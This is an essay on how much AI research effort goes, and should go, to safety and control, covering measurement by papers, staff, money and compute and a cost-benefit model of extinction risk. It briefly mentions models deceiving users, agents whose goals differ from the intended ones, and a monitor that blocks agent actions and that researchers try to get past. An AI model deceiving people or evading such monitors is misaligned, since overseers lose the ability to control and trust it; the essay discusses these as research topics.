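# What Share of AI Research Effort Should Go to Safety and Control

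## What is being divided, and who decides

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) work both on making AI systems more capable and on making them less likely to cause serious harm. Both kinds of work draw on the same pool of skilled people, money and compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI models), so anyone who funds AI research also divides these resources between the two, whether or not they mean to. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, do this when they assign staff and chips to projects. Governments and charitable foundations do it when they choose which proposals to fund. Proposed shares for safety work range from a few per cent to as much as capability work receives, or more.

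### Capability, safety and control

Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things faster or more cheaply. For example, a team doing capability research might test a new way of filtering training data, hoping the next model will write better code.

Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. One example is looking for ways to catch a model giving false but convincing answers. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) lists that problem alongside robustness (how a model behaves in situations it has not met before), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and testing models for dangerous abilities.

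Control research is the part of safety research concerned with keeping an AI system from doing serious harm even if its goals are not the intended ones. A simple example is a monitor that checks each action of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, before the action runs. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, uses one on the agents working inside the company. In August 2026 the monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Designing such a monitor and trying to get past it are control research, while running it every day is closer to an operating cost.

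Many projects make a model both safer and more useful, such as training it to follow instructions more faithfully. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want labs to publish how they use their compute. They count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety, though they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. Counting every project with a safety benefit as safety research would make the same lab's safety effort look larger. Bengio and colleagues also draw the boundary broadly, since their list includes work on bias and on the values of the many populations that AI will affect.

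### Shares, ratios and totals

The safety share is safety research as a percentage of a stated total. The safety-to-capability ratio is safety research divided by capability research. If the total contains only these two kinds of research, the ratio is the safety share divided by the remainder. A share of 6 per cent leaves 94 per cent, so the ratio is 6 to 94, or about 1 to 16. A share of one third gives a ratio of 1 to 2, and a share of one half gives parity, a ratio of 1 to 1.

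Most totals include more than research. A lab also uses compute for inference, which means running a trained model, mostly to answer customers' requests. Dean and Larsen give an illustrative breakdown of one lab's compute. The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) shows it alongside a breakdown for the same lab after a deliberate shift away from capability research.

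| Per cent of all compute | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64 | 19 |
| Other research, including safety | 4 | 11 |
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2 | 1 |
| Models that check for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |
| **Other research as a share of research compute** | **6** | **37** |

If we assume for simplicity that all of the "other research" is safety research, safety gets 4 per cent of all compute before the shift. Research as a whole gets 68 per cent, so safety's share of research compute is about 6 per cent. A critic who quotes 4 per cent and a defender who quotes 6 are describing the same chips. Someone who also counts the misuse checks as safety could fairly quote 8 per cent of all compute.

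The move from the first column to the second also shows how a share can mislead. Safety compute rises less than threefold, but its share of research compute rises about sixfold because the lab cuts capability research at the same time. If the lab had kept safety research at 4 and only cut capability research to 19, the share would still have risen from 6 to 17 per cent.

The share also depends on which resource is counted. Anthropic proposed compute allocation as a public measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and estimated that its own safety work used about 6 per cent of research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). IT之家 reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so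 a compute share doesn't represent the whole effort well. For example, a lab could assign a sixth of its researchers to safety but only a twentieth of its compute.

### Who can move what

A frontier lab has the most direct control over the split. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the lab's choice as dividing a fixed stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. A lab also decides whom it hires and when it releases a model, but it cannot make any of these decisions for its rivals.

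A government funder works mostly outside the labs. It can pay for university research through grants, and Bengio and colleagues add prizes and advance market commitments, in which the funder promises to pay for a result before it exists. Their co-author Frank Hutter, in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, gives governments two tasks, funding academia and regulating companies so that they have an economic reason to shift resources towards safety.

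Philanthropists who fund safety work usually have no capability budget to cut, so they can raise safety's share of the world's AI research only by funding more safety work, through salaries, fellowships and grants to independent groups. Much of their money also depends on how well the AI industry does. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) names frontier lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation among the sources, and suspects that the technology investors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI as well. A crash in AI company valuations would therefore shrink safety budgets too.

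A regulator can change what research labs find worth funding by changing what labs must do, even if it funds no research itself. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to make developers legally accountable for harms they could have foreseen, and want governments ready to license the most capable systems or halt their development. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a lab may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. A regulator can also limit how much a lab gives up for safety. In Gan's model, the regulator caps how much service customers may lose and how long a lab may delay any capability.

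Which of these people *should* decide is a separate dispute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and therefore objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the company proposing this is winning the race.

### Why the next unit matters more than the average

Each of these decision-makers can choose only where the next researcher, grant or block of chips goes, because past allocations can't be redone. The relevant measure is therefore the marginal return, meaning what the next unit of effort adds, rather than the average return on all effort so far.

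Suppose a lab gives compute to a safety team in equal blocks. In a year, the team settles ten open questions with the first block, six more with the second, three with the third, and one with the fourth. These are diminishing returns, in which each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. With a fifth block, the team would probably settle less than one question. If a second safety team, working on equally important questions, would settle three with one more block, the lab should give the next block to the second team. The first team's average of five questions per block would mislead the lab, because it overstates what another block would add. An average can also understate what more effort would add, as when a young field has a poor average only because its first money went on training people.

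Returns diminish partly because research needs several inputs at once. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it this way: researchers without compute cannot find out which ideas work, and compute without researchers has nothing worth running. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

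If compute doubles while labour stays fixed, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37. If both inputs double, progress doubles. The formula describes progress in AI capabilities, and the exponents for safety research may well be different, but a large grant of compute to a safety team too small to use it will still produce less progress than the size of the grant suggests.

### Four positions

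Many researchers think the safety share should rise a great deal. Bengio and colleagues ask companies and public funders to commit at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety, which Gillian Hadfield, a co-author, calls "the minimum" in the Oxford statement. They argue that more research may well make progress, because bigger models alone will not solve the open safety problems, as they might capability problems, and comparatively few people have worked on many of them. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes giving safety a quarter of compute once models reach a set score on a capability index, and more after that. Support for some increase is broad. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, cited in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey result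 doesn't show how large an increase they wanted, though, and the case for a large one depends on additional safety research being worth a lot.

Some people doubt that more funding would produce much more good safety research, because they think the field is short of good people and ideas. In late 2025 MATS Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise juniors, even where money is available. The scarcest skill was research taste, a sense of which problems are worth pursuing. Newcomers are not scarce. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, fellowship programmes expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Many programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and many still leave places empty. On this view, a sudden rise in funding would mostly bid up salaries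 or pay for weaker work. The argument is stronger for the next year than for the next five, because today's juniors can become supervisors. It also applies more to money than to compute, because an existing team may be able to use extra compute at once.

A third camp cares more about the pace of capability progress than about the share. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that labs must slow the growth in capabilities so that prevention has time to keep up. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note in *How to pace the US frontier* that more than 1,000 frontier lab employees have signed an open letter asking the US government to support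 the tools for such pacing. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. If this camp is right, a lab that doubled its safety share while its capability research grew as fast as before would still not have enough time, because some safety work takes time however many people do it.

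Finally, some industry leaders hold that safety is part of a good product, so the market supplies much of it unprompted. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, which gives labs "a strong natural incentive" to align them, and he notes that Meta delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports this in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, along with the view of Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the choice between speed and safety is a false one. Amodei relies on a related force. He writes that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies take much more interest in it. The incentive is real, but it looks strongest for failures that customers notice and dislike. It is weaker for harm to third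 parties, or for a disaster too rare to affect sales. Industry insiders who spoke to Mills (2026) for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* doubted that the race for AI supremacy and the push for safety could be reconciled.

### The inputs to a decision

The four camps disagree about quantities that one can at least try to estimate, and each estimate feeds into the next. The first is the present share of AI research effort that goes to safety and control, stated with the total it is a share of. The second is the value of lowering the hazard, which is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The third is how much another unit of safety research would lower the hazard. The decision-maker then has to correct the third estimate for spillovers and complementarity. Spillovers are progress in one kind of research that results from effort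 spent on the other. Complementarity means that more of one kind raises the marginal return of the other.

With those estimates, a decision-maker can compare marginal returns and choose a split. A lab must then take the compute from its customers or its capability researchers. Timing also matters, because money spent today cannot be spent later, when people know more. The ability to decide later has its own value, called option value. The history of public science budgets gives some idea of how far and how fast funders can move a share in practice. Rivals may also change the answer, since a lab that diverts effort to safety on its own can lose ground to one that does not. The last step is to write the split down as a rule that an outsider can check, such as a set-aside, which reserves a fixed part of a budget for one purpose.

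## Measuring the current share in papers, people, money and compute

Estimates of the share of AI research that goes to safety range from about 2 per cent to more than 8 per cent. Much of the spread comes from whether people count papers, researchers, money or compute. The estimates also depend on which research people classify as safety research, and that choice alone can more than halve the result.

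### Aim, topic or effect

If safety research is defined as work *meant* to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, projects are classified by their researchers' aims. This definition suits a lab, which can sort projects by why it started them without predicting how they will turn out. But aims are often mixed, and a researcher applying for a safety grant or a lab that wants to look responsible has a reason to mention the safety aim first.

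Outsiders rarely know why a lab started a project, so they usually identify safety research by topic. They list safety subjects, such as interpretability, and count the work that falls under any of them. A title and abstract are normally enough to classify a paper, so a small team with a language model can sort tens of thousands. The measured share depends on the list, and lists differ a great deal.

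Dean and Larsen's rule counts any project that improves capabilities as capability research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) work out a fuller definition, also based on effect. They want a limit on capability work to slow AI progress even when companies relabel their projects to get round it, so they would rather count a harmless project as capability research than let one that advances capabilities escape the limit. They point out that the simplest definition to meet their criteria would count everything an AI company does as capability work, but they make exceptions, partly so that labs can spend their remaining compute on safety.

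A safety share measured with such a definition will be low by design. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That is sensible for limiting compute, but it would be a bad rule for measuring safety research, much of which needs little compute.

The three tests give different answers for training on human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. A researcher may do this to stop a model from giving dangerous advice, which makes it safety research by aim, and most topic lists would put it under alignment. But the same training makes the model more useful to customers, so by effect it is capability research. Even the lab may be unable to separate the two. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes how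 the company uses reinforcement learning, after the initial training on text, to teach models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be honest and harmless.

Interpretability usually counts as safety research if work is classified by topic. If it is classified by aim, the answer depends on the researcher, since one may want to catch a model deceiving its users while another wants to know why some models learn faster. If it is classified by effect, the work stops counting as safety research once somebody uses a finding to build a better model, and nobody can know at publication whether that will happen.

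Robustness research is hard to classify for a different reason. Much of it concerns adversarial robustness, meaning how well a system withstands inputs designed to fool it. For example, a car maker wants its cameras to recognise a stop sign even if a prankster has put stickers on it. Success prevents accidents and also makes a better car, so the work is safety research by topic but also improves capabilities. The engineers might not say that they work on AI safety.

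Topic lists disagree on how to classify work on hallucination, where a model states something false as if it were true. Bengio and colleagues list it as safety research, while other lists put it under reliability. Judged by its effect, it is clearly capability research, because a model that makes fewer things up is more useful for almost any task.

These choices change the numbers a lot. From 2019 to mid-2026, three of the main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers. Of these, 2,328 (4.2%) count as safety papers under a list of 17 safety topics. The table below shows how the share changes without the largest disputed topics. Training on human feedback would fall under alignment training.

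| Safety papers counted | Number | Per cent of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 topics | 2,328 | 4.2 |
| Without adversarial robustness | 2,030 | 3.6 |
| Without alignment training | 1,871 | 3.4 |
| Without interpretability | 1,671 | 3.0 |
| Without all three | 916 | 1.6 |

A sceptic could defend 1.6 per cent. Someone who shares the broad view of Bengio and colleagues would add papers on hallucination and bias, which this count leaves out, and would get more than 4.2 per cent. Both figures are defensible, but they aren't comparable because they rest on different definitions. A funder who wants to track the share over time should therefore use one definition throughout.

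### Papers

For the conference count, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of every accepted paper and put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Explainable AI means methods that give reasons for a system's output, such as why it refused someone a loan. It is close to interpretability, which the count treats as safety, so an author's choice of words could decide a paper's class.

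Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3 per cent in 2026 (999 papers), with an especially steep rise between 2023 and 2024. The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year, but the three conferences have had similar shares so far. The average of 4.2 per cent for the whole period is a poor guide to the present because more than 40 per cent of the safety papers date from 2026. Without that year, the average is about 3 per cent.

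Because only a few papers in a hundred are about safety, even a low error rate can noticeably inflate the count. If the model wrongly classed 1 per cent of the other papers as safety, it would add about 535 papers, almost a quarter of the safety total. The error rate was lower than that in 2019, when the model classed only nine of roughly 3,000 papers as safety, so it can't have wrongly added more than about 0.3 per cent of the rest. The rate could be higher now if more authors mention safety in the abstract of a paper that is mainly about something else.

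The count also covers only papers that the conferences accepted. Much safety research appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, so the conference share understates the output of people who work mainly on safety. Control research may be especially undercounted. Only 9 of the 2,328 safety papers are about control, and another 53 are about monitoring. These numbers may be low only because people who work on control publish elsewhere, so a funder could be wrong to conclude that almost nobody works on it.

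The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide, uses a much broader definition and gets a lower share. For *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO trained a machine-learning model to find articles on any topic commonly linked to AI safety or security. It found about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023. Yearly output more than quadrupled over that time, but safety still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research because the rest of the field was growing too.

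ETO's share is lower than the conferences' despite its broader definition, partly because ETO counts AI research of every kind with an English title and abstract, while the three conferences select from work at the front of machine learning. ETO's figure also covers earlier years, and safety's share at the conferences was much lower too before it jumped between 2023 and 2024. ETO's 2 per cent is therefore best read as a past share, not the current one. If articles were weighted by citations instead of counted equally, safety's share would be about 3.5 per cent, because the average safety article is cited 28 times and the average AI article 16 times.

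ETO has since published counts for 2019 to 2024, by country and by organisation. Authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 of the articles, or 21 per cent, which implies a world total of about 56,000. The rise from the earlier edition's 45,000 isn't reliable evidence of growth, because ETO's method or data must have changed between the two editions. In the earlier edition, Americans contributed to 30 per cent of the articles, or about 13,500. Replacing 2018 with 2024, a much busier year for safety research, should have raised that number, but it fell. Within the newer edition, the annual number of articles grew by 66 per cent in the United States and 365 per cent in China from 2019 to 2024.

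Article counts are an especially poor measure of safety research at frontier labs. In ETO's newer data, the ten companies with the most safety articles include Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Bosch has 93 articles, and the tenth-ranked company has 76.

Counting the labs' own publications should get closer to frontier research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model rated how likely each piece was to be about safety, based on its title, and a statistical model used those ratings to estimate each lab's safety share over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell markedly at Anthropic, the lab with the strongest reputation for safety.

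Readers soon questioned the result for Anthropic because the count used posts from the company's main research pages, while Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment site. One reader listed 15 examples. If half of the original 86 posts were about safety, adding those 15 would raise the share from 50 to 57 per cent. If the missing posts are mostly recent, they could explain part of the decline.

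Another reader raised a problem that better data collection can't fix. Labs publish safety research but keep secret most of the work that improves their best models, so their publications overstate safety's share of their research. DeepMind's publications also have an error in the other direction, because they include a lot of science that has little to do with its language models. With errors this large in both directions, the count can't be used to rank the labs.

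### People

A headcount is closer to what most people mean by effort. Calculating a share from it requires counting safety researchers and all AI researchers by the same rule, and safety researchers are hard to find.

Counting safety researchers from the staff lists of organisations known for safety research would miss the people who now write most conference papers on safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on a list of those active in AI safety, which includes the frontier labs. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with a readable full text had one, or 16 per cent. The search probably overlooked about a tenth of the links, but correcting for that would barely change the share. Counting everyone the staff lists miss as a safety researcher would give too high a number, since many of them may write one safety paper between other projects.

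Working time is a better measure than headcount. If a typical fellowship lasts three months, the 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts for 2026 would do as much work as 500 to 625 people employed for the whole year. Counting each fellow as one full-year researcher would overstate their work fourfold.

Publications are a less reliable guide than staff lists to how many safety researchers each lab employs. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the conference safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. These counts don't show that DeepMind has twice as many safety researchers as Anthropic, because the difference may come from how often each lab submits papers to conferences or how often its staff help with projects that other people lead.

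Even a perfect staff list would not measure all research effort, because people no longer do all of the research. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). At a lab with the same proportion, where 15 per cent of researchers work on safety and each researcher leads an equal amount of work, the safety staff would lead about 11 per cent of the research (15 per cent of the remaining 74 per cent). That would be all of the lab's safety research if the model led only capability projects. If the model led only safety projects, the safety share would be about 37 per cent.

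Headcounts are still the right measure for some decisions. A funder deciding whether to train more newcomers needs to know how many senior people could supervise them, which paper counts and compute shares don't measure. Staff shares would be most useful if each lab published the number of people in both kinds of research and the rule it used to separate them.

### Money

In principle, money is the most complete measure, because a budget covers both salaries and chips. In practice, spending by philanthropists, governments and labs is hard to add up. A foundation may publish its grants, but a grant labelled AI safety can pay for a conference or a policy campaign as well as research. A government agency can fund safety research through a general computer science programme whose budget doesn't mention safety. A lab may use the same engineers and data centres for safety research and other research,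 so it has to decide how to divide the shared costs before it can state a figure.

The acknowledgements in the conference papers give some idea of where philanthropic money comes from, but not how much there is. Authors credit Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, in 120 of the safety papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. If this pattern holds for research outside the conferences, a change in Open Philanthropy's priorities could shift total philanthropic funding.

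For a lab, one can get a rough figure for compute, which is only part of the spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic's compute spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. Gan, who draws on Anthropic's accounts, puts paying customers at 27 to 38 per cent of compute spending at most. Suppose that everything else, between 62 and 73 per cent, goes to R&D. Anthropic's estimate that safety takes 6 per cent of R&D compute then implies:

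- 3.7 to 4.4 per cent of all compute spending
- $220 million to $260 million a quarter
- about $1 billion a year

This figure leaves out salaries and assumes that an hour on a chip costs the same whoever uses it. The true figure may well be lower, because some of the remaining compute must go to uses other than research. The figure covers only one lab, whose compute spending has recently doubled about every six months, so it will soon be out of date.

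The same billion dollars is about 0.1 per cent of the nearly $1 trillion a year that, by Epoch AI's figures, the industry is investing in chips and data centres. That percentage is a poor measure of safety's share of research because it compares one lab's research with construction worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most resources together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of the rest would probably never have gone to frontier research, whether on safety or capabilities.

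Price changes can also distort spending figures. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, so a lab that spent 30 per cent more on compute for safety research in that period may have paid for no extra research. Safety's share of spending is less affected, because capability researchers pay the higher price as well. But capability research probably uses more compute for each dollar of salary, so a rise in chip prices would lower safety's share of total spending even if nobody changed what they were working on.

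### Compute

Anthropic, a frontier lab, estimated that safety work used 6 per cent of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. The company chose to track compute partly because outsiders could check it, and described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like this one. Until they do, the 6 per cent depends on how Anthropic labels its own projects, including borderline cases.

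A week is a short time over which to measure safety's share of R&D compute. If a training run using 30 per cent of that compute ended and the lab used the chips to serve customers instead, safety's share would rise from 6 out of 100 to 6 out of 70, or almost 9 per cent, even though safety researchers had gained no compute. A lab could also choose a week that made it look good. An average over several months would be harder to manipulate and would give outsiders a better picture of the lab's priorities. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if labs coordinate to slow down.

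EconoTimes reports that Anthropic estimated AI-driven R&D took about 12 per cent of R&D compute in the same week. That is twice safety's share, but the two figures may overlap because AI agents can do safety research, so one can't add them or conclude that all the agents are working on capabilities.

Researchers who model the problem sometimes assume a larger share for safety. Gan starts with 5 per cent of all compute going to safety and 50 per cent to capability research, which gives safety 9 per cent of research compute, one and a half times Anthropic's estimate. Gan presents these shares as assumptions, and anyone applying the model to a real lab should replace them with that lab's own.

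Some safety spending does not go to research. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent to compute use, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Monitoring therefore uses about a sixth (20/120) of the total compute for the systems it covers. An R&D share leaves out this operating cost. Counting it as safety research could make a lab's safety share jump without any new experiments, but omitting it entirely would hide compute that the lab could have used for something else. It is probably best to report monitoring and safety research separately.

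Anthropic's caveat that safety research needs less compute is fair. Reading a model's answers to look for deception takes very little compute, while a frontier training run needs a great many chips for weeks. Gan goes further and assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety at the usual share needs no dedicated compute, because the lab learns it by, for example, studying models it has already released. But the caveat doesn't show that 6 per cent is enough. A safety team may use little compute because its experiments need little, or because it can't get more. To tell which is true, one would have to ask how long safety researchers wait for chips and what projects they have given up for lack of them.

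It is also unclear how well compute measures progress in capabilities. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress (better methods for building and training models) has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, needed fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. If a new method lets a lab train an equally good model with half the compute, capability researchers can do about twice as much with the same chips, but safety's share of compute would not change.

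Research compute still matters, because researchers need chips to test new methods. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration of research at Anthropic to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive would also buy them more compute to test their ideas, and that allowing for this brings AI's part below 50 per cent. If he is right, R&D compute is a much better measure of capability effort than the size of the largest training run. It is still incomplete, because two teams with the same chips can differ greatly in the quality of their ideas.

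Finally, safety's share of research effort can fall while the amount rises. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025. A lab growing at that speed could halve its safety share in a year and still double the compute its safety researchers use. The share matters more if the dangers grow with the compute that goes into capabilities, while the amount matters more if safety researchers have a fixed list of experiments to run.

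### Matching the measure to the decision

A lab deciding its own split should look at compute and staff together, because a team short of chips has different needs from a team short of people. An outsider who can get only one number from a lab should probably ask for safety's share of R&D compute over several months, along with short descriptions of the projects it includes. The outsider can then reclassify borderline projects and recalculate the share. In the table below, the figures for people and money are indirect, so they aren't directly comparable with the shares of papers and compute.

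| Measure | Recent figures | What it misses | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 8.3 per cent of accepted conference papers in 2026; about 2 per cent of AI articles worldwide in 2018–2023 | Secret capability research, safety work in blog posts and preprints, and the cost of each paper | Which topics a public or philanthropic funder should support |
| People | 16 per cent of safety papers in 2026 had a link to a known safety organisation, frontier lab or funder | Part-time work, research that AI systems lead, and differences in experience | Whom to hire, and how many newcomers to train |
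| Money | Roughly $1 billion a year for safety compute at Anthropic, before salaries | Changes in prices, shared costs, and safety research under other budget headings | How large a grant programme or national budget should be |
| Compute | About 6 per cent of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026 | Safety work that needs few chips, better methods, and daily monitoring | How a lab should divide its chips, and what it can promise outsiders |

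## Working out how much risk reduction is worth

Economists use the value of a statistical life to put a price on small risks of death. The US government generally uses $10 million when it sets health, safety and environmental rules, as Gilson (2026) notes in an interview with the Stanford economist Charles Jones. The figure adds up what many people would each pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, and it is not a limit on what one should pay to save a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death among them.

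Extinction would kill everyone, so the calculation has to count the whole population. About 340 million people live in the United States, and at $10 million each, their lives are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending $1 billion on safety research is therefore worth the cost for Americans alone if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 3.4 million. Anthropic spends roughly $1 billion a year on compute for safety research.

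The answer depends heavily on the dollar value placed on each life. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses two methods that give lower values, the judge Richard Posner's figure of $50,000 a life and the total wealth of the world, and puts the cost of human extinction at about $540 trillion. That is less than a sixth of the cost for the United States alone using the government's figure per life. But counting wealth leaves out most of what people would pay to stay alive, since people who own almost nothing also want to live.

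None of these prices includes any value for people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending against catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the interests of all future generations, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

### Jones's model

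Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with Covid-19. Faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent, Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP by reducing economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so similar spending might be worthwhile. Jones doesn't rely on this comparison, noting that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount. The comparison is also inexact because 0.3 per cent was the risk people faced, and giving up output removed only part of it.

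In the model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption c and spending on safety x. At the end of a period of about ten years, humanity goes extinct with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If humanity survives, the person gets the rest of their life, which has the value V. The person chooses x to make this total as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the utility, or satisfaction, that the person gets from consumption, and β reduces the value of the future a little because it is later. At the best choice, moving another dollar in either direction no longer helps. Economists call this the first-order condition:

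u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the utility of the last dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in extinction risk from the last dollar of safety spending, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones then rewrites the condition in terms of s, the share of income that goes to safety:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × extinction risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones thinks 0.01 is a cautious figure. He takes the risk to be 1 per cent and values a life at 180 years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by the $56,000 an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying these three numbers gives 1.8 per cent of GDP.

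For a fuller answer, Jones has to assume how the risk falls at every level of spending. In his baseline, no amount of money can remove more than half of the 1 per cent risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent would halve the removable risk that remained. Under these assumptions, he finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

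Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from a range of 0 to 2 per cent and varying the other assumptions widely. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, mostly because the risk was tiny or the money did little to reduce it. The average rose to 18.4 per cent when he gave some weight to one future generation, and to 20.7 per cent when he allowed risks of up to 10 per cent.

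### An error in the units

These results are too high. Jones values removing all the removable risk in his baseline at 60 per cent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 per cent a year for ten years adds up to 158 per cent of one year's GDP, which is more than that full value, yet it removes only two-thirds of the risk. The error arises because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending against ten years of income. This makes the benefits look ten times larger, relative to the costs, than they are.

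Information security research offers a separate check. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection is never more than about 37 per cent of the expected loss, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The same ceiling applies to Jones's risk formula. In his baseline, the ceiling is 22 per cent of one year's GDP, or about 2.2 per cent a year over ten years.

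The table below compares Jones's figures with the results of the same model when both costs and benefits are in years of GDP.

| Optimal safety spending, per cent of GDP a year | Jones | Units corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1 per cent risk) | 15.8 | 0 |
| 2 per cent risk | 23.2 | 0 |
| 80 per cent of the risk is removable, not 50 | 20.8 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20 per cent of the removable risk, not 50 | 7.2 | 0 |
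| Baseline, with weight on one future generation | 29.5 | 5 |
| 5 per cent risk | – | 8 |
| 10 per cent risk | – | 16 |

In the corrected baseline, the first dollar of safety spending brings only about 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero. Most of the simulated runs would also give zero. If people care only about themselves, the risk has to exceed about 2.4 per cent before any spending is worthwhile, but above that point the best amount rises quickly.

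Jones's conclusion that at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified therefore holds only if the risk is larger than his 1 per cent or if we give some weight to future people. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. But the survey didn't limit the risk to the next ten years, so those figures may be too high for his model.

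### Guessed risks and assumed effectiveness

One objection is that all such risk estimates are guesses. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists estimates from close to zero (Yann LeCun) to almost 100 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky), including 0.38 per cent from "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In the corrected model, a 0.38 per cent risk justifies no spending, while a 10 per cent risk justifies spending almost a sixth of GDP.

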